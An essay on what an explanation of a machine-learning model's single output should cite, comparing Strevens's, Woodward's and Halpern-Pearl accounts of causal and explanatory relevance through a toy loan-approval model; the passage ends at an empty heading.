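# Which causes an explanation of a model's output must cite, and whether relevance is objective

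## What does it mean to explain a model's output?

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as the details on a loan application, and returns an output, such as an approval. Many current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetical units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, which a training procedure has adjusted using large amounts of data. Nobody writes down the rule that a trained network follows to get from input to output, so when a customer or an engineer asks why it gave a particular answer, someone has to work that out afterwards. The field that tries to do this is called explainable AI or interpretability. Some of its work serves people without technical training, while one branch, mechanistic interpretability, looks inside networks for the mechanisms behind their behaviour.

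The fact that an explanation has to account for is its *explanandum*. The philosopher Andrés Páez points out in *Axe the X in XAI* that researchers try to explain two very different things, a single prediction and the whole function that a model computes. What follows is mostly about single predictions, where the explanandum is that one model gave one output on one input.

### The record that always exists

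A model's output can always be explained by listing every operation the network performs on the input, layer by layer, up to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this trace the "straightforward explanation". For a network f and an input x with f(x) = y, it amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y. The trace is also exact in a way that records in other sciences hardly ever are. Anyone with the weights can read every value without measurement error, rerun the computation, and change any number in it to see what happens.

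Yet hardly anyone who asks why a network gave an answer wants this. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) begin *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* by asking how much of the work of explaining thought would remain if neuroscientists could record neural activity at any level of detail and intervene on it with limitless precision. A long line of writers in cognitive science has answered that most of it would. Researchers often have that kind of access to artificial networks, and they still have the work of explaining them left to do.

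Perhaps the record is not an explanation at all. Philosophers disagree about this. Adrian Erasmus and two co-authors argued in 2021 that it is one, using Carl Hempel's model of explanation, on which to explain a fact is to deduce it from laws and initial conditions. For an image classifier, they list the weights, the architecture and the input values, and the classification follows. A longer deduction is still a deduction, so complexity takes nothing away. Páez objects that Hempel wanted laws of general form, whereas a list of one network's weights is a heap of particular facts. That seems right, though it counts only against the use of Hempel's model. Páez also objects that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many settings of them would predict equally well. This runs two things together. The training data may leave many settings open, but the trained model has just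 one of them, and its owner can look it up. (A customer refused a loan cannot, of course.)

So we can count the record as an explanation without much harm, as the limiting case that leaves nothing out. But it serves most purposes very badly, and asking why is more useful than deciding whether it counts.

A trace of a model's computation can fail to explain its output, most obviously because it is too long. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression. A good explanation is shorter than the data it covers because it exploits some regularity in them, whereas a trace exploits none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false positives in the field, cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting parts. But even a short trace can fail, because it doesn't distinguish the steps that determined the output from those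 that made no difference. It also covers only one run, so finding out what would have happened with other data requires running the model again.

The European Union's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a version of this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought this had to include the mathematical formula behind her score. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the law, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result.

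The Court reasoned that the customer needed the explanation to contest the decision, so its ruling gives little guidance on what people with other purposes need. An auditor confirming that a given model produced a logged output needs the full trace, and an engineer looking for a numerical bug may need it too. Even for the customer, being brief did not make an explanation adequate. The scoring company had told her briefly that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting", and the Austrian court saw clear signs that the information she received did not match the actual profiling, which rated her as not creditworthy.

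An explanation of a single output can be shorter than the record and still be entirely true, because citing two causes and leaving out a thousand others does not make a statement false. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, holds that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model. That is plausible for surrogates, which are simpler models that researchers build to stand in for the whole of a complicated one, but it does not carry over to explanations of a single output.

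### Causal models and interventions

We need a *causal model* to say what would have happened otherwise. In the definition Geiger and colleagues use, a causal model consists of a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a mechanism for each variable. The mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of certain other variables, called its parents. Running the model means starting with the variables that have no parents and working forward.

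Their first example is a small logic circuit with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 when A₁ and A₂ match and 0 otherwise, and B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1 when B₁ and B₂ match. When all four inputs are 0, B₁, B₂ and C are all 1.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a particular value from outside and lets the effects follow. Formally, it replaces the variable's mechanism with a constant, so the variable no longer depends on its parents. If an intervention sets B₂ to 0 in the circuit, C changes to 0, but A₃ and A₄ keep their values, which would otherwise have made B₂ equal to 1. An intervention can be any causal process that comes from outside in the right way and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* puts it, "has no essential connection with human action".

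Interventions give counterfactual statements a definite meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) writes **y**<sub>v←v′</sub> for the output a system would have produced, given what it actually did, had the variable v taken the value v′ while all other external factors stayed fixed. Unlike an economist, someone studying a neural network doesn't need to guess at the equations, because a network together with a range of inputs is already a causal model, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out. The model's variables are the network's activations (the values its units take on an input), and its arrows follow the network's computation graph.

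A factor is *causally relevant* to an outcome when at least one suitable intervention on the factor changes the outcome, even if others do not.

### A loan model and two applicants

Consider a model that decides loan applications from three yes-or-no features: sufficient income (I), a clean credit history (H) and a guarantor (G). It approves an application if the applicant has both the income and the history, or has a guarantor:

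approve = (I and H) or G

The application form also includes a postcode (P), which the model doesn't use as an input. But postcode correlates with income in the population, because people with higher incomes tend to live in certain districts.

| Income (I) | History (H) | Guarantor (G) | Output | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | decline | |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | approve | |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | decline | |
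| 0 | 1 | 1 | approve | |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | decline | |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve | Applicant One |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve | Applicant Two |

Postcode has no column because the output in each row is the same whatever the postcode. Both applicants get their loans. Applicant One has the income and the history but no guarantor, and Applicant Two has all three. Now intervene on one feature at a time, leaving the rest of the application as it is:

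| Change | Output for Applicant One | Output for Applicant Two |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 1 to 0 | decline | approve |
| History from 1 to 0 | decline | approve |
| Guarantor to the other value | approve | approve |
| Postcode to another value | approve | approve |

A lender's files would show approvals clustering in better-off districts, so knowing an applicant's postcode would help someone predict the decision. But changing the postcode on the form would not change the decision. Causal relevance depends only on the effect of setting a value, not on what can be predicted by observing it, so postcode is not causally relevant here.

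No single change alters the output for Applicant Two, so that applicant's column is blank for income, history, guarantor and postcode. Postcode still differs from the other three. The truth table contains pairs of rows that differ only in income and have different outputs, such as Applicant One's row and the row with I = 0, H = 1, G = 0. It contains similar pairs for history and for guarantor, but none for postcode. Income is therefore causally relevant to what this model does, even though removing it doesn't change Applicant Two's output. Accounts of explanatory relevance differ on whether income is relevant to *this* approval.

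The example also shows that a full record can fail as an explanation even when it is short. Here the record fits on one line: 1 and 1 gives 1, and 1 or 1 gives 1, so approve. Applicant Two could read that in a few seconds and still wonder whether the guarantor had been necessary.

### Input features and internal components

The tables concern inputs and outputs only. An explanation can also cite what happens in between.

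Interpretability researchers use "feature" both for a property of an input, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge, and for a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) traces the confusion to two aspects of a representation that philosophers distinguish: its content, which is what it represents, and its vehicle, which is the internal item that does the representing. Below, "feature" means a property of an input, and "component" means anything inside the network.

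Components need not be single neurons. Geiger and colleagues show how a small neural network with thirteen variables can implement the matching circuit described above. B₁ corresponds to a pair of units in the first hidden layer, and it counts as 1 when the two have equal values. The circuit leaves out four other units, in the second hidden layer. The circuit is still a correct causal description of the network, in the sense that intervening on B₁ or B₂ has the same effects as the matching intervention on the hidden units.

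An explanation that cites a feature is compatible with one that cites a component, because features cause activations and activations cause the output. The two explanations pick out different links in one causal chain, but they need different evidence. Testing a feature means editing the input, while testing a component means disabling it (ablation) or overwriting its activation with another value (patching). Knowing how features affect the output does not reveal how the network computes it, because many different algorithms can compute the same function. Williams and colleagues give this as a common motive for looking inside networks. Even a complete truth table for the loan model would not show which algorithm the network uses. The table would be enough for an applicant, who can improve a credit history but has no access to the activations, but not for an engineer who has to repair the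 network.

### Three questions

People who argue about explanations of models often run together three questions.

One question is which factors are causally relevant to the output. For the loan model, we can answer this from the truth table. Income, history and guarantor are relevant, and postcode is not. The same sort of question applies to a large network, but answering it takes many interventions.

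Another question is which of the causally relevant factors an explanation should cite, that is, which have *explanatory relevance*. Asked about Applicant Two, one loan officer might mention only the guarantor and a colleague only the income and the history, and neither would have said anything false about the model.

It remains to ask what, if anything, makes such a choice correct. The two loan officers accept the same truth table, so no further experiment on the model will settle their disagreement. Some rival explanations, by contrast, disagree about what the network computes. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two research groups each gave an apparently valid account of the mechanism in the same model. The two mechanisms were inconsistent with each other, so at least one account must be wrong.

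Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a successful network contains a unique "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of its own learned structures. They also hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts and goals of whoever wants it. These claims are compatible because only the second is about what to cite. The ur-explanation concerns what there is to find in the network, and a person's goals affect how much of it to report and at what level of detail.

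"Objective" can mean independent of anyone's interests, as a stone's mass is. It can also mean having a definite answer once someone has specified the question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the second sense when it calls explanation an "objective inference problem" while denying that a network has any single correct explanation.

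## When is a cause relevant to an explanation?

The most permissive answer is that every cause is relevant. David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which contains its causes, the causes of those causes, and so on. His example is a car crash involving an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. If any one of them had been missing, the crash would not have happened, or would have been much less likely. But the history also contains the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. If one person says the tyre was the cause and another blames the drink, Lewis thinks they may agree about the history and disagree only about which part of it is most salient for some inquiry.

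Information about an event's causal history doesn't have to name a cause. Suppose a CIA agent was present when an official suddenly died, and someone tells us the agent's presence was a coincidence. That explains something, because it rules out a plot. Even saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" tells us a little, because it rules out the possibility that opium is inert and merchants have been secretly giving patients a real sedative.

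Lewis doesn't think all such information is equally good. It may be false, too thin, already known, hard to take in, or about a part of the history that the listener doesn't care about. But these faults can spoil information on any subject, such as Melbourne's trains and trams. On his view, then, philosophers have no special relation of explanatory relevance to analyse, because ordinary good sense about what to tell people is enough to choose what to say about a causal history.

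Two cases challenge this account. One, from Wesley Salmon, concerns a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills don't explain why he didn't become pregnant, and Lewis can agree, since the man would not have become pregnant without them either. But the pills presumably affected his body, so they would have been among the causes to cite if we had asked why his body was in exactly the state it was in at a given time. They are irrelevant only because we asked about *whether* he became pregnant.

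In the other case, someone throws a rock at a window and a passer-by catches it. The window's survival depended on the catch, and the catch depended on the throw. Lewis counts a chain of such dependences as causation, so the throw belongs to the causal history of the window's survival. Yet it would be absurd to say that the window is intact because someone threw a rock at it. Lewis could reply that the throw is a cause but not the sort of information we wanted. That reply relies on the relation he hoped to do without, because we wanted to know what made a difference to the window's survival. A neural network can contain the same arrangement, if one unit lowers an answer's score and a later unit responds by cancelling that effect.

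### The least that still secures the outcome

In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens builds his account on that relation. Some causal details affect how a thing happens but not whether it happens. A good explanation omits them and gives the least detailed causal story that still necessitates the outcome, or at least makes it highly probable. He calls this the kairetic account, from the Greek *kairos*, a decisive point.

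The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes how he gets there. He takes the raw causal influences from fundamental physics and then puts them through a procedure:

1. Collect true statements that *causally entail* the outcome. The outcome must follow from them deductively, and the derivation must mirror the causal process that produced it. Deriving an effect from its cause can do this, but deriving a cause from its effect cannot.
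2. Delete every statement that the entailment doesn't need.
3. Weaken the remaining statements for as long as they still entail the outcome. "A rock of 400 grams hit the window" becomes "a sufficiently heavy rock hit the window".
4. Stop before the statements cover very different causal processes. Without this limit we could weaken the statement again, to "a rock or a sonic boom hit the window".

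The last condition is *cohesion*. A description is cohesive if the concrete processes that would make it true are neighbours in a space of causal similarity, and Strevens expects physics to supply that space.

For Applicant One, who had the income and the history but no guarantor, we might start with these statements:

- The applicant earns €41,000 a year, which the form records as sufficient income (I = 1).
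- The applicant has a clean credit history (H = 1).
- The applicant has no guarantor (G = 0).
- The applicant lives in a certain postcode.
- The model computes approve = (I and H) or G.

We can remove the postcode. We can also remove the missing guarantor, because the other statements entail approval whatever the guarantor field contains. We must keep income and history, but we can weaken the exact salary to "enough to count as sufficient" and the rule to "the model approves anyone with sufficient income and a clean history". The resulting explanation is roughly what a sensible loan officer would give.

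But we can weaken the explanation further by keeping the full rule and replacing the facts about income and history with "the applicant has either sufficient income and a clean history, or a guarantor". This is true and still entails approval. It is also useless, because it holds for everyone the model approves, and only the cohesion requirement rules it out.

For Applicant Two, who had all three features, the procedure produces two explanations, one citing income and history and the other citing the guarantor. Strevens counts a factor as a difference-maker if it appears in any such explanation, so all three qualify.

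Strevens's account handles the caught rock, since we can derive an intact window without mentioning the throw. If we take the throw for granted and ask how the window survived it, the catch becomes a difference-maker. Strevens calls what we take for granted a *framework*. Angela Potochnik, in *Explanation and Understanding*, illustrates the idea with a man who survives being poisoned. Given the poison, the antidote made the difference to his survival. A framework can also include the assumption that some mechanism does its job, without specifying how, and explanations outside physics constantly rely on such assumptions.

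### Who decides what is similar?

The example of a man who takes birth control pills is harder for Strevens than it looks. "He took the pills" and "nobody who takes the pills becomes pregnant" together entail that he did not become pregnant, and neither statement can be removed without breaking the entailment. Strevens has to say that this derivation mirrors no causal process. That is true, since the pills work by suppressing ovulation and the man does not ovulate, but the reply depends heavily on what "mirrors" means.

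Ned Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, argues that Strevens's definition of causal entailment doesn't exclude unused backups. He imagines five neurons. C fires and makes D fire, which makes E fire. A also fires, and would have made E fire through B if C hadn't blocked B. Clearly E fires because of C, and A is a backup that was never used. Now suppose that A also gives off radiation that makes E fire green instead of red, so A has some influence on how E fires. We can derive that E fires from A's firing, the wiring, the absence of interference and the laws that neurons obey, and the derivation fails without the statement about A. Hall goes through Strevens's definition and finds nothing in it that excludes this derivation.

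Ordinary programs contain backups of this kind. Many programming languages evaluate an "or" from left to right and skip the rest as soon as one part is true. If the loan model runs that way, for Applicant Two the program finds the income and the history and never reads the guarantor field. A program that always reads all three fields has the same truth table. So we can't tell from the truth table whether the guarantor helped to produce *this* approval, and we have to look at how the computation ran.

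The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether physics, or any science, offers a principled basis for the judgments of similarity that cohesion requires. Strevens treats aerofoils of different materials and flexibility as very similar. Yet if two people throw nearly identical rocks at a bottle along nearly the same path, and one rock arrives a moment before the other, he has to treat the two processes as very different. Otherwise the later throw would count as a cause of the shattering. The review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the book gives no way to measure cohesion, or the generality and accuracy that Strevens wants to balance against it.

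Physical closeness seems to be entirely the wrong test for computations. Whether an approval through a guarantor is physically close to an approval through income and history depends on how a compiler happened to arrange the instructions on a chip, so the same loan model might get a different result on another computer. Strevens could put the hardware into a framework, but he exempts whatever a framework black-boxes from the cohesion requirement, and then it is hard to see what rules out the useless disjunction.

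Hall suggests looking for the standard of similarity in the way people organise causal knowledge. He compares this to arranging a sequence of numbers. A sequence that begins 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 5 looks disordered, but when we write it in rows of four, the columns are the odd numbers, the powers of two, the Fibonacci numbers and the primes. The arrangement makes the sequence easier to understand without adding any new facts about it. Similarly, two causal processes would count as similar if grouping them helps us state informative generalisations that hold widely. This would separate guarantors from good credit histories, since lenders know quite different things about each. It would also make relevance depend partly on what is useful to reasoners like us, which Strevens wanted to avoid.

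Potochnik objects to the demand for cohesion itself. The Lotka-Volterra equations describe how populations of predators and prey rise and fall together. They apply both to lions hunting zebras and to spiders catching flies, though the two kinds of hunting have little in common physically. Strevens lets biologists use the equations inside a framework, but he ranks the resulting explanation below one that spells out the mechanism of predation. Potochnik sees no sign of this ranking in scientific practice. Biologists routinely explain things by fitness, heritability and camouflage, and they seldom try to eliminate these notions. She would treat explanations within frameworks as full explanations and let the interests of whoever is asking set the framework. Strevens would leave the other planets out of an explanation of Mars's orbit because their pull is so slight. But the explanation must include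 them if someone takes the Sun's pull for granted and asks why Mars has the exact orbit it does.

Strevens could answer that scientists ought to rank explanations his way, although he presents his account as a description of what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a better defence. When very different systems behave alike, we want to know why, and an explanation that treats the likeness as a coincidence seems incomplete. That is right, but the likeness is a separate thing to explain. We can explain why the zebras declined this year without explaining why flies follow the same equation.

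### What would have changed the outcome

James Woodward starts from a different question, namely how the outcome would have changed if someone had intervened. Thomas Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, sets out his conditions for a minimally adequate explanation of the fact that a variable Y took the value y. The explanation must contain:

1. a true statement that some variable X, distinct from Y, took the value x;
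2. a causal claim Y = f(X) that correctly describes what Y would be under interventions on X, and on which at least one other value x′ would have given Y a value y′ ≠ y.

The causal claim has to hold over some range of interventions, but it needn't hold under every possible one. For example, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far we stretch it (Hooke's law), but this stops being true once the spring breaks.

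A standard example is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. At a distance r from a wire with charge density λ, the field's strength is λ/2πrε₀, where ε₀ is a constant. Coulomb's law, together with the wire's shape and charge distribution, lets us derive this formula. The law also lets us work out what the field would have been if someone had bent the wire into a loop. The wire's colour is irrelevant because repainting it would not change the field. The pills are irrelevant for the same reason, and so is the thrown rock, since preventing the throw would also have left the window intact.

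Woodward holds that an explanation is deeper when it answers more questions about what would have happened if conditions had been different. Galileo's law v = gt gives the speed of a falling body near the Earth's surface. Newton's law of gravitation is deeper because it also covers falls from much greater heights, or on a planet with a different mass.

For Applicant One, Woodward agrees with Strevens that income and history are relevant and postcode isn't, but his conditions also make the missing guarantor relevant. If the applicant's income had been insufficient, the model would have declined the application, but only because there was no guarantor. Strevens can omit that fact because he asks what secured the approval, and income and history secure it with or without a guarantor. Woodward asks what would have undone the approval, and that depends on there being no guarantor (G = 0). An applicant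 who wants to know whether they would still have been approved after losing their job needs to know about the guarantor.

None of Applicant Two's features passes the simple version of Woodward's test. Blanchard illustrates the usual repair with a vote. A measure passes if at least one of two people votes for it, and both do. Changing either vote alone would not have changed the result. But if the second person had voted against, changing the first vote would have changed it, so the first vote counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the second. In the loan model, income counts as a cause because it would make a difference if there were no guarantor. Most interventionists accept a repair of this general form but disagree about which imagined circumstances to allow.

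Strevens prizes generality in an explanation, whereas Woodward denies that an explanation improves merely because it applies to more systems. If a group of neurons explains some behaviour in one species, we learn nothing more about what the behaviour depends on in the original species by finding the same group in ten others. By the same reasoning, we may learn a lot about networks by finding one network's mechanism in many others, but this doesn't deepen the explanation of the original network's output.

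### The choice of variables

Woodward lets almost anything count as a variable, as long as it can take at least two values. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that this openness ruins his account of which explanations are best. The example is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. Consider three explanations:

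- The target was scarlet rather than cyan.
- The target was red rather than some other colour.
- The pigeon saw a red target, or got food, or had its chin tickled, or received an electric shock to the cerebellum, rather than none of these.

Almost everyone prefers the explanation that cites red. Woodward's reason is *proportionality*, which requires a cause to be just specific enough for its effect, so that its alternatives correspond to the effect's alternatives. But scarlet and cyan also correspond to pecking and not pecking. If we also require the cause to cover the full range of conditions under which the pigeon would peck, red is better than scarlet, but the long disjunction is better than either.

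Perhaps we should also prefer relationships that depend on fewer background conditions. This favours red over the disjunction, because the disjunction covers more than one route to pecking and each has its own requirements, such as good light for seeing colours. Franklin-Hall replies that we can write all those requirements into the variable. The new variable has one value in every circumstance where the pigeon would peck and another value everywhere else, so it passes all the tests but explains almost nothing.

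The problem also arises beyond the pigeon example. A boom in the number of foxes may explain why there are so few rabbits. An ecologist wouldn't improve this explanation by saying that there had been either a fox boom, a flood, an influx of hunters, an outbreak of rabbit influenza or an earthquake. Franklin-Hall thinks interventionists need a further limit on which variables an explanation can use. The limit could be metaphysical, allowing only natural properties, or pragmatic, for example favouring variables that people can manipulate.

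Blanchard replies that they need no such limit to resist the disjunction. The explanation citing red contains everything in the one citing scarlet and more, since changing the target to cyan is one way of making it not red. The disjunction, however, doesn't contain everything in the explanation citing red. It implies that the pigeon would not have pecked if someone had removed the red target and also made sure that there was no food, tickling or shock. It doesn't imply that changing the colour alone would have prevented the pecking, because it leaves open the possibility that the pigeon pecked because of a tickle.

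This works well for Applicant One. If told "you had either the income and the history, or a guarantor", the applicant would not know whether a lower income would have led to rejection.

Even so, the reply assumes that we already know what it means to change only the colour. Suppose we describe the pigeon's situation with two different variables, whether it was tickled and whether exactly one of "red" and "tickled" is true. These are logically independent too, but changing the first while holding the second fixed means changing both the tickling and the colour. So what counts as changing one thing depends on which variables we start with. A loan application form lists its variables, but a neural network has no such list for its internal activations, which we can describe neuron by neuron or along new axes that each mix many neurons.

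### How much detail?

Woodward's standard of depth seems to reward detail, since an account that includes a system's inner workings lets us answer every question that an account without them would, and others too. The philosopher Carl Craver openly demands such detail. A clinical trial may establish that a drug brings recovery without showing how, and Craver would say that we don't yet have a mechanism. He is almost as critical of the Hodgkin-Huxley model of how nerve cells fire, a major achievement of twentieth-century biology. He calls the original model a "mechanism sketch" because it gave a role to channels opening and closing in the cell membrane but did not specify which molecules opened and closed them.

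Taken literally, the demand for detail never ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that those who want mechanisms usually think explaining a gas's behavior by its moving molecules improves on explaining it by pressure and temperature. They don't usually ask for the exact forces between the molecules, although these also make some difference to how the gas behaves. In 2020, Craver and David Kaplan tried to say when a mechanistic explanation is complete enough. Marcin Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* applies this tradition to neural networks and lets practical considerations and the interests of the people involved set the lowest level of description.

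Defenders of abstraction think that detail can make an explanation worse. Magnets and fluids behave alike near certain critical points, and physicists explain this by showing that most of the microscopic differences between them don't matter. Elliott Sober answers that extra detail can't do much harm, because at worst it "explains too much". But the link between smoking and lung cancer seems to be a counterexample. Tobacco smoke contains various carcinogens, each of which accounts for only some of the cancer cases. Replacing "smoking" with a single carcinogen would make the explanation more detailed but would leave out what most of the cases have in common.

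Woodward suggested in 2021 that an explanation can leave out fine details when a coarser variable *screens them off*, meaning that once we fix the coarse variable's value, the details make no further difference to the outcome. For example, in the small network that implements the matching circuit, once we know whether the two units that correspond to B₁ have equal values, knowing their exact values doesn't help us predict whether the output is 0 or 1. We can test this directly in a network by varying the fine details while holding the coarse variable fixed.

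Much of the dispute also comes from not specifying exactly what is to be explained. Suppose a larger loan model produces a score of 0.83 and approves anything above 0.5. Nearly every activation may affect the third decimal place of the score, while very few may affect whether it exceeds 0.5. Explaining why the score was exactly 0.83 would therefore take a long answer, but the applicant asked only about the approval.

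### Are these causes at all?

In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Stefan Buijsman denies that inputs and activations cause outputs, which everything so far has assumed. He thinks a trained model is an abstract object that approximates a mathematical function, and that we study the model to learn about that function. The model is also software, which he takes to be a specification that many machines can carry out. A specification has no causes or effects, and although the computer running it does, Buijsman thinks we aren't trying to understand those physical events.

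Buijsman still keeps most of Woodward's framework. Outputs depend on inputs, in that a different input could have given a different output. He finds that changes to a model can satisfy all four of Woodward's conditions on interventions once we remove the word "cause". However, he loses the direction of explanation. Causes explain effects and not the reverse, but mathematical dependence can run both ways. Existing software can take a desired output and compute the nearest input that would produce it. To explain why inputs explain outputs and not the reverse, Buijsman appeals to the order in which a machine executes the instructions, and so to the causal process he had set aside.

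His view has some merit, since Woodward himself treats some explanations as non-causal even though we can intervene on the factors they cite. The Königsberg bridge puzzle is whether a walker can cross each of the city's bridges exactly once. A builder could change the answer by adding a bridge, but the answer follows mathematically from the layout of the bridges. Similarly, once we fix the function f and the input x, it is a mathematical truth that f(x) = y.

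But mathematics alone cannot establish that a particular machine computes f, or that the word "approve" appeared on a lender's screen this morning. A researcher who overwrites an activation halfway through a run changes the physical state of a memory chip, which changes the output. Michael Rescorla argues that a computational explanation is causal in Woodward's sense if it correctly describes how outputs vary under interventions on inputs. Rabiza likewise treats artificial neurons as mathematical abstractions of parts of the hardware.

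So the answer again depends on what is being explained. Some facts about models have purely mathematical explanations. Buijsman mentions a theorem showing that, except in special cases, no model can satisfy three common statistical definitions of fairness at once, and no intervention on a running computer will change that. For a single output on an ordinary run, the causal and mathematical readings cite the same features, because a machine that works properly gives the same answer as the function. The readings differ when the machine malfunctions. If a memory fault flips a bit and the screen shows "decline" for Applicant One, the function still assigns "approve" to that application, and only a causal explanation can cite the fault.

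## What would a minimal and complete causal explanation contain?

Strevens asks which factors ensured an outcome, and Woodward asks which changes would have prevented it. Computer scientists have defined both ideas precisely enough for a program to check, so we can work out which causes we would cite under each definition for the two loan applicants.

### Actual causes

In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an influential definition of when one event in a causal model causes another. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern changed it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Most of the work below uses the 2015 version.

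It needs some notation. A *context* u fixes everything that the model takes as given from outside, so in the loan model a context is one applicant's form. (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in model M in context u. [X ← x′]φ means that φ would be true after an intervention that sets X to x′, where X may be one variable or several. Then X = x is an *actual cause* of φ in (M, u) if:

- **AC1.** Both happened: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.
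- **AC2.** There are other values x′ for X, and a possibly empty set W of variables with actual values w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. In words, changing X while holding W at the values it actually had would have prevented the outcome.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

When W is empty, AC2 is the "but-for" test that lawyers use. AC3 excludes causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

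Applicant One had no guarantor, and changing either the income or the history alone would reverse the approval, so each is an actual cause. The lack of a guarantor is not an actual cause, because adding one would never have led to a refusal, but it is part of the context in which we test the income.

Applicant Two had all three features, and changing any one of them alone would not change the decision. Changing both the income and the guarantor would, and so would changing both the history and the guarantor. So "I = 1 and G = 1" is one actual cause, "H = 1 and G = 1" is another, and each feature is only *part* of a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because the applicant had more than enough to secure the approval. Halpern's example is a forest that burns down after a lightning strike and a dropped match, when either would have been enough. Under his definition, the lightning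 is only part of a cause of the fire. That sounds odd, but he suggests that what we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in his sense.

Under the earlier versions of the definition, the lightning is a cause by itself, because we may imagine that nobody dropped the match. Blanchard illustrated the same repair with two votes, but it can count too many things as causes. Suppose an applicant has sufficient income, a bad credit history and a guarantor. Under the 2001 version, the income is a cause of the approval, because we may imagine that the history was clean and the guarantor missing, even though the income plainly did nothing for this applicant. (The original counterexample concerns a prisoner and two guns, but its equation has the same form as our loan rule.) The 2005 version avoids this mistake with an extra condition, and the modified version avoids it because we may hold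 other variables only at their actual values.

The modified definition can also handle unused backups, such as the guarantor field in a loan program that stops once it has found the income and the history. We can add two variables for the two routes to approval, R₁ = I ∧ H and R₂ = G ∧ ¬R₁. For Applicant Two, R₁ is 1 and R₂ is 0. If we hold R₂ at 0 and set the income to 0, the output becomes a refusal. Income and history are now each a cause on its own, and the guarantor isn't part of any cause. Halpern uses the same method for a case where two people throw rocks at a bottle and one rock arrives first.

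Adding R₁ and R₂ changed the causes without changing the truth table. Halpern accepts this because he thinks that including variables for the mechanism in a model suggests we care how the outcome came about.

### What the asker doesn't know

An actual cause belongs to one context, but people who want an explanation often don't know everything about the context they are in. Halpern later gave a definition of explanation that allows for this, and Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply it to neural networks. It is relative to a set K of contexts. X = x is an explanation of φ relative to K if:

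- **EX1(a).** In every context in K where X = x and φ are both true, at least one of the facts in X = x is part of an actual cause of φ.
- **EX1(b).** Setting X to x secures the outcome throughout K: (M, u′) ⊨ [X ← x]φ for every u′ in K.
- **EX2.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies EX1.
- **EX3.** X = x and φ are both true in at least one context in K.

Let K contain all eight possible loan forms. Relative to K, approval has two explanations, "income and history" and "guarantor". EX3 requires only that an explanation be true of *some* form, so we must also require that it be true of the applicant in question. Applicant One then has the first explanation, and Applicant Two has both.

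So the guarantor alone explains Applicant Two's approval, although it isn't an actual cause on its own. Chockler and Halpern defend this result with an election in which a candidate needs only one vote. If two people vote for the candidate, the actual cause of the win is both votes together, but either vote alone is a good explanation. They criticise an earlier adaptation of the definition, by Mothilal and colleagues, which required an explanation to contain a whole cause in every context. Under that requirement, if there are three possible voters, only all three votes together count as an explanation. Similarly, a cat's ears and nose may be enough for a classifier to label a picture "cat", and so may its tail and hind paws, but under the stricter definition an explanation would have to cite all of them.

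K can also be smaller. Someone who already knows that Applicant One has a clean history and no guarantor is considering only two forms, one with sufficient income and one without. When K contains only those two forms, income alone is the explanation. This makes precise the idea that what we should cite depends on who is asking. K depends on the person, but once K is chosen, the definition determines the explanation.

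Real classifiers rarely allow guarantees over every context, so Chockler and Halpern also use partial explanations, each with a pair of numbers (α, β). β is the probability that setting X to x secures the outcome. α is the probability that X = x is part of a cause of the outcome, given that X = x and the outcome occurs. Setting income to sufficient secures approval in six of the eight loan forms, so β is 3/4 if all forms are equally likely. Sufficient income is part of a cause of approval in two of the three approved forms that have it, so α is 2/3.

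These numbers can mislead when an outcome is very common. Most people don't have brain tumours, so if the probabilities come from the general population, a single pixel of a scan can score highly as an explanation of the output "no tumour". Chockler and Halpern would take the probabilities from patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and would require values very close to 1. An explanation would then have to cover every place where a tumour was likely, which is closer to what a radiologist would point to.

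### "Why?" and "why not?"

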